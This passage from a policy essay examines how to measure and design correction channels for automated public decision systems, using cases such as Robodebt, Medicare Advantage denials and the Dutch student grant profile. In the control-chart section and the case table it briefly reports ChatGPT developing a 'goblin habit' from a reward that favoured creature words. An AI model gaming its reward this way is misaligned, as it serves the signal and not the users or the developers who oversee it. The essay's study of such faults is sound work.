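There is no evidence yet on how the high-risk duties work. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a person can complain to a regulator under Article 85, but an agency can't be in breach of the high-risk duties because they don't yet apply. For high-risk systems already in use, Article 111, as adopted in 2024, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply,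 unless they significantly change a system's design before then.

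## How to measure whether a correction channel works

To measure how well a correction channel works, an agency has to estimate how many faults occurred as well as count how many the channel fixed. A complaints office that fixes 50 faults a year is doing well if there were 60 to find, but badly if there were 5,000. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require organisations to monitor many high-risk systems, but an agency can monitor a system for years without knowing how many faults it misses.

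### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection lag | Time from the fault entering use to someone able to act recognising it |
| Share of faults found | Faults the channel found ÷ all faults in the system |
| False alarms | Alarms that did not concern a real fault ÷ all alarms |
| Share of affected people repaired | People who got back what they lost ÷ all people the fault harmed |
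| Time to repair | Time from someone recognising the fault to a harmed person getting back what they lost |
| Recurrence | Corrected faults that came back ÷ all corrected faults |

A channel can do well on one measure and badly on another. Robodebt's detection lag was arguably zero, but its time to repair will be many years for some claimants. An agency can avoid false alarms by acting only on overwhelming evidence, but it will then find fewer faults.

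Average correction times can make a channel look faster than it is because they leave out uncorrected faults. The United Kingdom's liver scheme took an average of about 1.7 years to correct the three faults it corrected. Including the five-year limit, a fault still in use in 2025, raises the average above three years, and the average will keep rising until the scheme removes the limit.

The share of faults found and the share of affected people who received a remedy are harder to calculate, because complaint records don't show how many faults exist or how many people they affected. For example, the American transplant network knows how many patients regained waiting time, but not how many had lost waiting time.

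### Why the reversal rate misleads

As with the reviews of Australia's aged care tool, the reversal rate on appeal does not measure the error rate across all decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 4,000 wrong. If people with a wrong decision are more likely to appeal and to win, the reversal rate can be far higher than the 4% error rate.

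| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 200 (5%) | 960 (1%) | 1,160 |
| Successful appeals | 160 (80%) | 48 (5%) | 208 |

The reversal rate is 208 out of 1,160, or 18%, although only 4% of decisions were wrong. Appeals corrected 160 of the 4,000 errors but replaced 48 right decisions with wrong ones, so wrong decisions fell only from 4,000 to 3,888.

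An official who sees only the reversal rate also cannot tell whether a rise means that the agency is making more errors or that the appeals process is improving. If the agency's errors increase from 4,000 to 8,000, the rate rises to 27.7%. If it still makes 4,000 errors but a new advice service persuades twice as many of the people affected to appeal, the rate rises to 27.1%.

Medicare Advantage shows how far apart the two rates can be. In this American programme, private insurers run publicly funded health plans, mostly for people over 65. Patients often need the insurer's approval before treatment, and insurers may use AI to review the requests. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had specialists re-examine a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization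 Requests Raise Concerns*, found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. But insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

Only 7.5% of denials in 2019 led to an appeal, and successful appeals reversed about 6% of all denials. Even if all the reversed denials had been wrong, appeals would have corrected only about half of the 13%. The true share is probably lower, because some appeals succeed when a doctor supplies a document missing from the original request. The 13% is also uncertain, since a simple random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

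The reversal rate also depends on what the reviewer has to lose. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's later figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
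| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers may be routinely refusing nursing care that they should approve. They may also prefer to grant appeals, because any appeal they reject goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. Successful appeals amount to 13%, 13% and 17% of all denials, which are much closer together than the figures in the last column.

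A new federal rule required insurers in several programmes to publish their reversal rates for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports average rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals, so a rate of 0% can mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or that it received none. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the share of all denials that were reversed on appeal, as they can from the 2019 figures.

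### Deciding a random sample again

An agency can estimate its error rate much more directly by drawing past decisions at random and having someone decide them again without seeing the original result. If 40 of 1,000 decisions prove wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

The margin of error depends almost entirely on sample size, so 1,000 cases are about as informative for ten million decisions as for 100,000.

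Small groups need to be sampled separately. A group that makes up 2% of cases contributes about 20 people to a sample of 1,000. If the system gets 10% of that group's cases wrong, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none of those errors. An agency could instead draw 500 cases from the group and 500 from everyone else, which would measure the group's error rate to within 2.6 percentage points. To calculate the overall error rate, it would weight the group's result at 2% and everyone else's at 98%. The overall margin of error would widen only from 1.2 to about 1.7 points.

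The standard the second decision-maker applies matters even more than the sample size. A reviewer who reapplied Robodebt's averaging would have reproduced every false debt, while one with payslips would have found them. The inspector general's reviewers applied Medicare's rules instead of the insurers' own, and found that some insurers' rules were themselves at fault because they added requirements that Medicare did not have, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Medicare's administrators completed the recommended guidance on such criteria in September 2023, more than four years after the sampled denials, and the recommended changes to their audits in July 2025. None of the inspector general's three recommendations was for insurers to look for patients they had already refused.

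American unemployment insurance has a permanent programme of this kind. Each state draws random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent investigators check them (U.S. Department of Labor, *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal*, 2026). In each state, they examine at least 150 denials of each of three types every year, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), written for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group. They conduct new interviews and collect new evidence, so they can catch a wrong entry that someone rereading the file would miss. However, the check is not blind, because they start from the existing file and examine only the type of reason the state gave for refusing the claim. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper.

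The programme also measures repair through an "adjusted" rate, which leaves out improper denials that an appeal or the agency had already corrected. In an example report that the U.S. Department of Labor produced for a fictional state, 11.55% of denials based on earnings were improper and 10.55% were improper and still uncorrected, so the state had already corrected about 9% of its errors. The report is based on 128 cases, which gives the first figure a margin of error of almost six percentage points. An annual sample of that size could miss a substantial change.

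Sampling can also help with diagnosis. In most states, an agency may have to consider a claimant's more recent wages if earnings in the usual period are too low. In the 2023 national sample, 56% of denials were improper where the agency had redetermined the claim without considering those wages. These denials made up 7% of all earnings-based denials but 36% of the improper ones. O'Rourke suggests that redetermined claims may be harder. Some of the improper denials may also be errors that the agency had already corrected, since redetermination is one way of correcting them. Either way, an investigator would know to examine these claims first.

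Finding errors does not guarantee that anyone fixes their cause. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by staff attorneys, who told the judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. Because the selection was random, researchers could test whether the reviews made a difference. *Quality review of mass adjudication* did so using nearly 600,000 cases and concluded that the programme was unlikely to solve the Board's longstanding problems with quality. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, said the results gave a "sobering picture" of agencies' ability to develop such programmes internally. The Board had reported 94% accuracy for 2018, which the researchers dispute in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. GAO, the federal audit office, found that the Board checks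 a random sample every month but has not fully assessed what causes its common errors.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare faults. Massachusetts has people re-mark 10% of the machine-scored essays in its school tests for grades 3 to 8, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. A technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and the state learned of it while school districts were checking preliminary results. If people had re-marked a tenth of those essays, they would have read about 140 with wrong scores, few enough among 75,000 that they could easily pass for ordinary disagreement between markers.

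Some agencies have people review only the cases where the software is least confident. This is efficient, but it misses errors the software makes confidently, including those that every version of a model shares and a self-consistency test cannot find. The Texas Education Agency sends human markers a random share of machine-scored answers as well as the low-confidence ones.

Agreement between staff and software is weaker evidence than an independent check. Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) says it checks whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as two rule-based sorting tools, and concludes that this ensures the tools have not introduced bias. The check can't ensure that, because officers and tools may share a bias, and because it leaves out applicants the tools did not find eligible.

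### Estimating the faults that nobody found

An agency that can't re-decide cases may still be able to estimate how many faults it has missed by comparing two channels. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose an audit finds 120 faults, complaints reveal 90, and 30 appear on both lists. Complaints therefore revealed a quarter of the faults the audit found. If they revealed a quarter of all faults, the total is four times 90:

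total = 120 × 90 / 30 = 360

The two lists contain 180 different faults, so the channels together have found half of the total. The audit found a third and complaints found a quarter. A standard version of the estimate that corrects for small numbers gives a total of 354 faults, with a 95% interval of about 268 to 440.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a fault's chance of being on the other, but this is often false. Auditors and complainants both tend to notice conspicuous faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If auditors avoid offices that already receive many complaints, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

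Mistaken complaints also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes the same effect from false entries in a different setting, links between mathematical results. If 30 of the 90 complaints were mistaken, and none of those 30 was on the audit's list, the estimate would drop from 360 to 240. The most serious problem is that the method cannot count faults that neither channel could detect. If another 200 faults left no trace in the files and gave nobody a reason to complain, the estimate would still be 360.

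*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents, keeping a complete hidden count of their actions, and repeatedly interrupting the software that delivered two of the logs. A third record showed the final state of the data the agents had changed. When the estimate used all three records, its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. When it used only the two logs that failed together, the interval contained the true count in 10 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

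Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs for technical reasons, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The failures in separate simulations are more worrying. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly wider than before, so the result would have looked normal to a user.

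The channels compared should miss different faults. Complaints and appeals are a bad pair because both depend on people who are willing to object. Complaints and a random audit are a better pair. No published evaluation appears to have used capture–recapture to count the faults of a public decision system, so the method's accuracy for this purpose is unknown.

Public databases of AI incidents are also hard to use as a pair. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for the OECD's monitor, and treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound because people underreport harm. The two databases define incidents somewhat differently, so their entries are hard to match, and both are likely to miss any incident that nobody reports publicly.

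### Alarms for change

A control chart shows whether an error rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Suppose an agency re-decides 1,000 random cases every month and normally finds that 4% are wrong. The usual limits are three standard errors on either side of that baseline, or 2.1% and 5.9%. If a software update raises the true rate to 7%, the next month's result has a better than 90% chance of exceeding the upper limit. If the true rate rises only to 5%, a result would take about nine months on average to exceed it. Adding up each month's excess over the baseline detects such small rises sooner.

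With these limits, one chart produces a false alarm roughly once in 370 months. An agency that keeps 100 charts, for different offices and groups, should expect a false alarm about every four months. Wider limits would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because an agency that resets it for each new version may never notice a habit that grows a little with each one, as ChatGPT's goblin habit did.

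A control chart will not flag a bad rule that staff or software have applied steadily since the first day, because the errors are part of the baseline, as they would have been with Idaho's formula or the kidney multiplier. If the agency in the example corrected the rule behind most of its 4% error rate, the rate would fall below the chart's lower limit and set off its first alarm.

Complaints can also warn of problems if someone pools them. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company, which has to respond. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) reports no known case where insights from the regulator's whole complaint database led to further enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying patterns in it.

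*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such patterns that runs as reports arrive. It flags a group when there is strong evidence that the group's share of reports exceeds its share of the system's users by a chosen factor, such as two. The threshold for evidence accounts for checking many groups after every report, so the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group stays below a chosen limit.

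Dai and colleagues applied the test to American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. Depending on the version, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in February or March 2021, after 34 to 69 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. This was a favourable trial, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

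A group may also be overrepresented in reports because its members report more readily. If a group makes 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most 1.25 times the average, then its risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The 1.25 limit needs separate justification because it can't be determined from the reports alone.

At the Dutch student finance agency, at least 79% of students who objected in the years examined had a non-European background, compared with 22% of grant recipients in 2014. At those rates, a version of the test with a 5% limit on false alarms would have flagged the group after roughly 30 objections. But the agency couldn't have run the test because it had no data on students' origins. Unlike a control chart, the test can detect a rule that has burdened one group since launch, but it will miss a rule that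 harms every group equally.

### Tests for a rule that was wrong from the start

An agency can find a choice that has never changed by altering one parameter, rerunning the system on past cases, and recording how many decisions differ and whose they are. In the Dutch points table, a 21-year-old university student living three kilometres from her parents scored 52, which made her medium risk. Setting the education factor to 1 for everyone raises her score to 65, which is high risk. Her classification therefore depended on a factor for which the agency had no reliable evidence.

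Zelnick and colleagues did much the same when they recalculated kidney scores without the multiplier. The multiplier determined whether 127 of their 1,616 patients crossed the waiting-list threshold during the study.

The test shows which choices most need a justification, but a parameter that changes many decisions may still be right. Counting twenty years of survival instead of five would reorder the liver list, and someone would still have to decide which order is better. Changing one parameter at a time can miss two that matter only in combination, so it is worth varying some together.

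The agency can then require a recorded reason for each influential parameter that states who chose the value, what evidence they had, which alternatives they rejected and what would make them reconsider. It can report the share of these parameters whose reasons an outsider can check. The education factor in the Dutch profile would not have counted towards that share.

A recorded reason may still be a bad one, as with the kidney multiplier, which had a published study to support it. But recording a reason lets people notice when it no longer holds. If the liver scheme's designers had recorded why they stopped at five years and when to check that reason again, the note would have prompted a review once longer records existed.

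Test cases with known answers can expose a bad rule without anyone having to understand it. Staff who know the law invent a person, work out the correct result by hand and run the case through the system. One invented person who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would have revealed Robodebt's fault before launch. If staff take the answers from the software or its manual, they will reproduce its mistakes.

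For many decisions, people know which way the answer should move when a fact about the case changes, even though nobody knows the exact right answer. Nobody could say exactly what care budget an Idaho resident should get, but adding a neurological impairment to an otherwise identical case should not lower the budget. The same kind of test would have caught the cancer fault in the liver score. An agency can run thousands of these paired cases automatically, but it needs a clinician or caseworker to choose the pairs, because some surprising results are correct.

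Cases with known answers can test the correction channel as well as the rule. Suppose an agency plants 50 invented cases with wrong decisions among the files its reviewers check, and the reviewers catch 30. Their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If they also found 90 real faults, the files probably contained about 150 real faults in total. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely when the people who invent them use only the kinds of mistake they already know about.

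## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to design a channel

People recognised some of these faults before launch, and others only after a decade or more. Government lawyers objected to Robodebt before it began, and a patient group objected to the liver scheme's five-year limit three years before that scheme launched. Detection lag in the table is measured from the day a fault entered use, so a fault recognised earlier has a lag of zero. In the last three rows, nobody has traced a harm to a particular arbitrary choice.

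| Case | Arbitrary choice | How it became entrenched | Who noticed first | Detection lag | What changed | Past decisions repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights | Older practice, promised savings, an ombudsman's clearance | Government lawyers | None | Averaging ended in 2019 | Refunds made; compensation continues to 2028 or later |
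| Australian aged care | Weights that no outsider could check, with no override | Criteria written into law | Assessors | Under a month for complaints; no faulty weight traced yet | Assessors can edit entries; new review route due in January 2027 | No search announced |
| Dutch student grants | Points for education and age | No record of reasons; selective checks seemed to confirm the profile | Lawyers and journalists, after officials neglected earlier signals | About 11 years | Random checks since June 2023 | Yes, without an application |
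| US kidney list | One multiplier for every Black patient | Laboratory reports and medical training | Medical organisations | About 20 years | Ban in July 2022 | Yes, where old blood tests survived |
| UK liver scheme | Counting only five years of survival | Reports that measured the scheme against its own aims | A patient group | Arguably none | Redesign under way | None announced |
| ChatGPT's goblins | A reward that favoured answers with creature words | Reuse of the model's answers in training | A safety researcher | About 4 months | Reward removed, training data filtered | Not needed |
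| US university admissions | Which of two similar models scored an applicant | Not entrenched (one-season trial) | Researchers, who designed the test | None | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Barcelona job matching | Unknown; nobody recorded the reasons | Secret software, unrecorded staff choices | An outside auditor | Unknown | No documented change | None reported |
| Canadian visitor visas | Unknown; sorting rules unpublished | Officers never see the sorting, so challenges can't reach it | Nobody | Unknown | Nothing | Not applicable |

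The rules that lasted longest all had some apparent support. Robodebt's defenders could cite the Ombudsman. The Dutch agency found misuse in a high share of the cases it selected, the kidney multiplier came from a published study, and deaths on the liver waiting list fell. None of this evidence tested the choice at the point where it did harm. The kidney multiplier was an average across everyone in the study, but it mattered for transplants only around a score of 20. To find such a fault, an official has to ask what evidence supports the specific number, as well as whether the system works overall.

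### Why some faults lasted longer

People who can see a harm can complain about it. Robodebt's victims received a demand for money, and many knew it was wrong. A Black kidney patient whose waiting time had not started received no notice, and her doctor had learned to treat the higher score as correct. Dutch students saw the fine but not the score that had led to the inspection, so their court victories changed how inspectors behaved on visits but not how students were selected for them.

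Visible harm led to early complaints but not to early correction. Robodebt ran for more than four years, while OpenAI dealt with the goblin problem in months. In both cases, the organisation responsible for the rule also decided what to do about complaints. But OpenAI lost almost nothing by agreeing with its critics, whereas the Australian government would have lost most of the savings it had budgeted for. An independent judge therefore matters most when an organisation has much to lose by admitting a fault. Robodebt had a tribunal to play this role, but its rulings applied only to individual debts.

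Missing records delay repair only when someone has to work out what the right decision would have been. The Dutch and Australian governments cancelled fines and debts because of how officials had reached them, so nobody had to find out where a student had slept or what a claimant had earned each fortnight. American hospitals, however, had to find an old blood test for each patient, and for many patients they found none. Australia's health department holds the answers that assessors entered, so it could run them through a corrected formula in bulk, though this would not fix errors in the answers themselves.

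The last difference is who loses when an error is corrected. Taxpayers share the cost of a refund, but restoring a patient's place in a queue moves other patients down it. The kidney network could restore places because most of the queue still existed. Nobody can reassign a liver that a surgeon transplanted in 2019, so any repair would have to give extra priority to people still waiting. Delay is worse in such cases because people die or become too ill for a transplant while the agency decides. In aged care, a higher funding level costs money and, if the budget is fixed, also lengthens someone else's wait.

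### Channels built for individuals

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, made 17 recommendations for American government systems after a workshop of officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. Their main idea is contestability by design, which means that an agency should work out how people will challenge decisions before it chooses a technology, and should reject any technology that makes a challenge impossible. The agency should also keep an "off-ramp", a way to stop automating even after spending heavily on the system. They wanted binding federal standards that would build on an executive order of October 2023, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

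Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong. The training data may be poor, the software may misstate the law, the facts about one person may be wrong, or an official may misread the output. Even a sound statistical tool will make some errors. An ordinary appeal works well for wrong facts about one person but poorly for software that misstates the law, because the same mistake recurs in every file.

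Yet people usually think of a channel as something for individuals. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed submissions to a public consultation on AI and found that respondents saw contestability as a way to protect individuals and emphasised human review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) recommends learning from administrative law. But Sales (2024), a judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, points out in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that administrative law is itself built mainly around individual justice. Sales notes that the court that reviews official decisions in England has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together.

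The people affected also tend to start with their own case. For the Delft University of Technology thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter in which their city told them that an AI system had flagged them for illegal holiday letting and threatened a penalty of up to €21,750. They generally wanted to clear their own name first. Some began to question the software, but only if they had not let the property at all, and they thought challenging it was more feasible as a group. They also felt that finding its mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

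All the interviewees had a university degree and none faced a real penalty, so people with less education or more at stake may respond differently. A few admitted that outside the interview they would not have read the information about the system, though reading it led some of them to raise concerns about the algorithm.

Asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal whether their appeals change the rule behind the decisions. In another of Yurrita Semperena's studies, in which 267 people judged loan decisions, explanations and a right of appeal made the process seem fairer. An agency could therefore improve its ratings by offering appeals that never change the rule.

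### Notices that state the deciding factor

A notice should explain why people got the result and, as Landau and colleagues add, what they would have to show to contest it. Yurrita Semperena's interviewees saw a typical technical explanation that listed features with their weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for an anonymous report. It did not satisfy them, and one said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

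A plainer alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result ("you would have received the loan if you had earned $5,000 more"). Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, warn that many such statements can be true at once. The 21-year-old Dutch student, for example, was on a basic vocational course, lived three kilometres from her parents and scored 78, well above the high-risk threshold of 60. She would have scored 52 at a university, and living much further from her parents would almost certainly have taken her below 60 too. The agency could truthfully have named only the distance, for which it had some evidence, and left out the course, for which it had no reliable evidence.

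Listing every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. A model may reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a non-white man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of changes. If each characteristic can change in one way, two characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own, so that the agency no longer chooses which ones they see.

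An agency could fairly object that this helps people cheat. A student who learned that distance mattered could register at an address further away. The limit on queries reduces that risk, and for a fraud profile an auditor could run the tests on the person's behalf. For most benefits the risk is smaller, since a claimant who wants to lie about her health can usually work out what to say without querying the model.

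Counterfactuals are also poor at exposing wrong data, according to Huang and Grote. Printing the recorded facts on the notice would help and would be cheap. An amputee who read that his assessor had entered "none" under foot problems would see the error without further explanation.

### Pooling complaints by rule

If an agency tags each complaint and appeal with the rule that produced the result, it can treat a hundred disputes about separate debts as one question about averaging. Landau and colleagues recommend watching the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may mean that the system needs redesigning or withdrawing. Sales suggests that courts use pilot cases and group litigation. Once there are signs of a systemic fault, he would also have courts require the authority to explain how the whole system operates, since the authority holds that information.

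Tagging takes staff time, and a complainant rarely knows which rule to blame. People with simple cases may also wait years for a lead case to finish. The agency can avoid this by correcting obvious errors immediately and still adding them to the pool.

The more serious difficulty is that a small pool of complaints doesn't show that a rule is harmless. Landau and colleagues observe that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest decisions, because they often can't afford a lawyer or take time away from work and caring. A rule that harms mainly such people may attract few complaints. Pooling can therefore prompt an investigation but can't show that one is unnecessary. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A cluster of similar complaints should meet the first standard even if no single complaint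 meets the second.

Someone then has to examine the rule itself. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that when the Commonwealth Ombudsman took up hundreds of complaints about Australia's aged care tool in April 2026, it at first examined the complaints and not the algorithm. Courts might not examine the rule either. Sales cites a 2021 judgment in which the Supreme Court warned that judges are poorly equipped to carry out a statistical assessment of whether a policy carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness.

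### An outside body with access and the power to suspend

One of Yurrita Semperena's interviewees wanted help from someone "equally informed but who did not build the system". An outside body needs the code, the parameters, the data and the internal advice to be equally informed. Landau and colleagues propose securing some of this access through purchasing contracts that require contestability and stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. Sales notes that courts can limit who sees a genuine trade secret, as they do in patent disputes.

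Reviewers who had access but couldn't force changes had a poor record in these cases. The health department merely noted the Ombudsman's main recommendation on aged care. If the Ombudsman had been able to suspend averaging in 2017, and had seen the documents that officials withheld, Robodebt could have ended more than two years earlier.

A government could object that an unelected body would be overruling its policies, and that suspending a system can do more harm than the fault. Suspending a benefits formula may leave people without benefits. If a liver allocation system were suspended, livers would still have to be allocated, and the old system did much worse in the designers' simulation. The power would be easier to defend if the body could suspend only the harmful effect, for instance by stopping new debts while payments continue, and if each system had a fallback that its owner had tested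 in advance. A time limit on suspensions and a right of appeal to a court would also help. The body should be able to demand the evidence for a five-year limit, but someone with political authority should decide how to weigh a young patient's later decades against an older patient's urgency.

This body would also need expert staff, who are scarce. Landau and colleagues propose central training for government, including the judges who hear benefit appeals.

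### Versions, logs and expiry dates

A reviewer can't diagnose a decision that nobody can reproduce. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to keep every version of a system, with its parameters, so that the same inputs still give the same output when someone challenges a decision. Storing old formulas costs little, but storing the personal data that went into them is riskier, because the records could leak or be used for another purpose, and data protection law discourages keeping them. An agency could keep the formulas permanently and the personal data for a fixed period, and give each person a copy of their own inputs, which would serve much the same purpose as old laboratory reports did for kidney patients.

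A log records which rule produced a decision but not whether the rule was still right. One rule that became outdated was in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, under which job seekers must complete set activities to keep their benefits. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. Nobody updated the largely automated system to match, and it wrongly stopped payments for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

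An expiry date would force someone to review the rule. The rule would lapse on a set day, or when the law behind it changed, unless the agency justified it again. If the liver scheme's five-year limit had expired in March 2023, five years after the launch, its owners could no longer have defended it by citing a lack of long-term data.

Renewal can easily become a formality in which an official copies out the previous reasons. If the agency misses the renewal date, claimants may be left with no rule at all. Both problems get worse as more rules are given expiry dates, so it makes sense to limit expiry to the few parameters that change the most decisions, to have someone other than the original author approve each renewal, and to name in advance the value that applies if nobody approves it. The earliest point at which a system can expire is the end of a trial period. One of the people Yurrita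 Semperena interviewed wanted a probationary period in which the system led only to first warnings, and Landau and colleagues say that nobody in a pilot should end up worse off than under the old system.

### Automatic review of similar past cases

When an appeal succeeds because of a fault in the rule, the agency can search for everyone else the rule affected. After investigating the compliance system, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended correcting large-scale automation errors "proactively and quickly", and the two agencies responsible accepted the recommendation (*Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, 2025).

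A duty to search would give agencies a reason to fight the first appeal much harder, because one concession could reopen thousands of files. This would hurt the first claimant, who may face expensive lawyers over a small debt. But the alternative was worse in Robodebt, where the department could give up one debt in private and keep collecting the others. A duty to search would have forced it to either repair similar cases or defend averaging at a higher tier, where the rulings were public. The law could protect the first claimant by requiring the agency to pay her at once and cover the costs of any further appeal.

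Leaving the search to the agency at fault is also risky. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) criticised how Australian agencies handle compensation for their own mistakes. An outside body could check a random sample of the files in which the agency found no loss. The kidney network gave up some of this protection when it accepted signed statements from hospitals instead of full lists.

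### When to leave an arbitrary rule alone

Many rules need a number, but it doesn't matter exactly which one. There are good reasons to have a deadline, even if nobody can explain why it should be 28 days and not 30. Changing it to 30 would make people learn a new rule that is no better justified.

English law also gives some weight to stability. Sales describes a growing acceptance that applying a policy consistently makes government more predictable, provided officials can make exceptions for unusual cases. In some circumstances a person has a right to have their case decided under the policy the state has adopted. Changing a rule can therefore be unfair to people who relied on it, and they may be entitled to a hearing before it changes.

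Equal treatment is a related argument against changing a rule. If it changes on 1 July, people who applied in June and people who applied in July get different answers. Models of nearly equal accuracy can disagree about many people, so switching models can create many of these differences for little benefit. An agency with no evidence that the new model is better has little reason to switch. But equal treatment supports keeping a rule only if the people the rule treats alike are alike in what matters. Robodebt used one formula for everybody, and the formula was wrong for people whose earnings varied.

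English judges have said that the expense of reopening old decisions will not deter them, and one wrote in 1967 that "even if chaos should result, still the law must be obeyed". Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and still ordered a remedy, and he cites several in which courts refused one partly because of the public consequences. He suggests orders that give an authority time to repair an expensive but generally effective system instead of scrapping it.

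The average Dutch refund was about €4,700, and administration cost about €1,400 per student. If each student had lost only €100, the same procedure would have cost €14 for every euro it returned. A flat payment to everyone on the list would be cheaper, so high administrative costs are first of all a reason to look for a simpler method.

The case for leaving a rule alone is strong when somebody has to choose some value, the plausible alternatives would do about equally well, the losses are small, and they don't keep falling on the same people. A 28-day deadline mostly qualifies, though someone who spent those days in hospital needs an extension. The Dutch education factor does not qualify, because the agency could have left it out and because the factor repeatedly raised the scores of students on vocational courses. The kidney multiplier does not qualify either, because the losses were large.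 Reliance on a rule is a reason to keep it only when the people relying on it are those the rule serves, so the savings the Australian government expected from Robodebt were no reason to continue it.

An agency that changes a rule needs to decide separately whether to revisit past decisions. It can still have good reasons not to reopen ten years of files, particularly if the losses were small or if restoring someone's place in a queue would now displace a person with a more urgent need. The expense of reopening files is a poor reason to keep money that the state had no right to collect, though it can justify paying everyone affected a standard sum.
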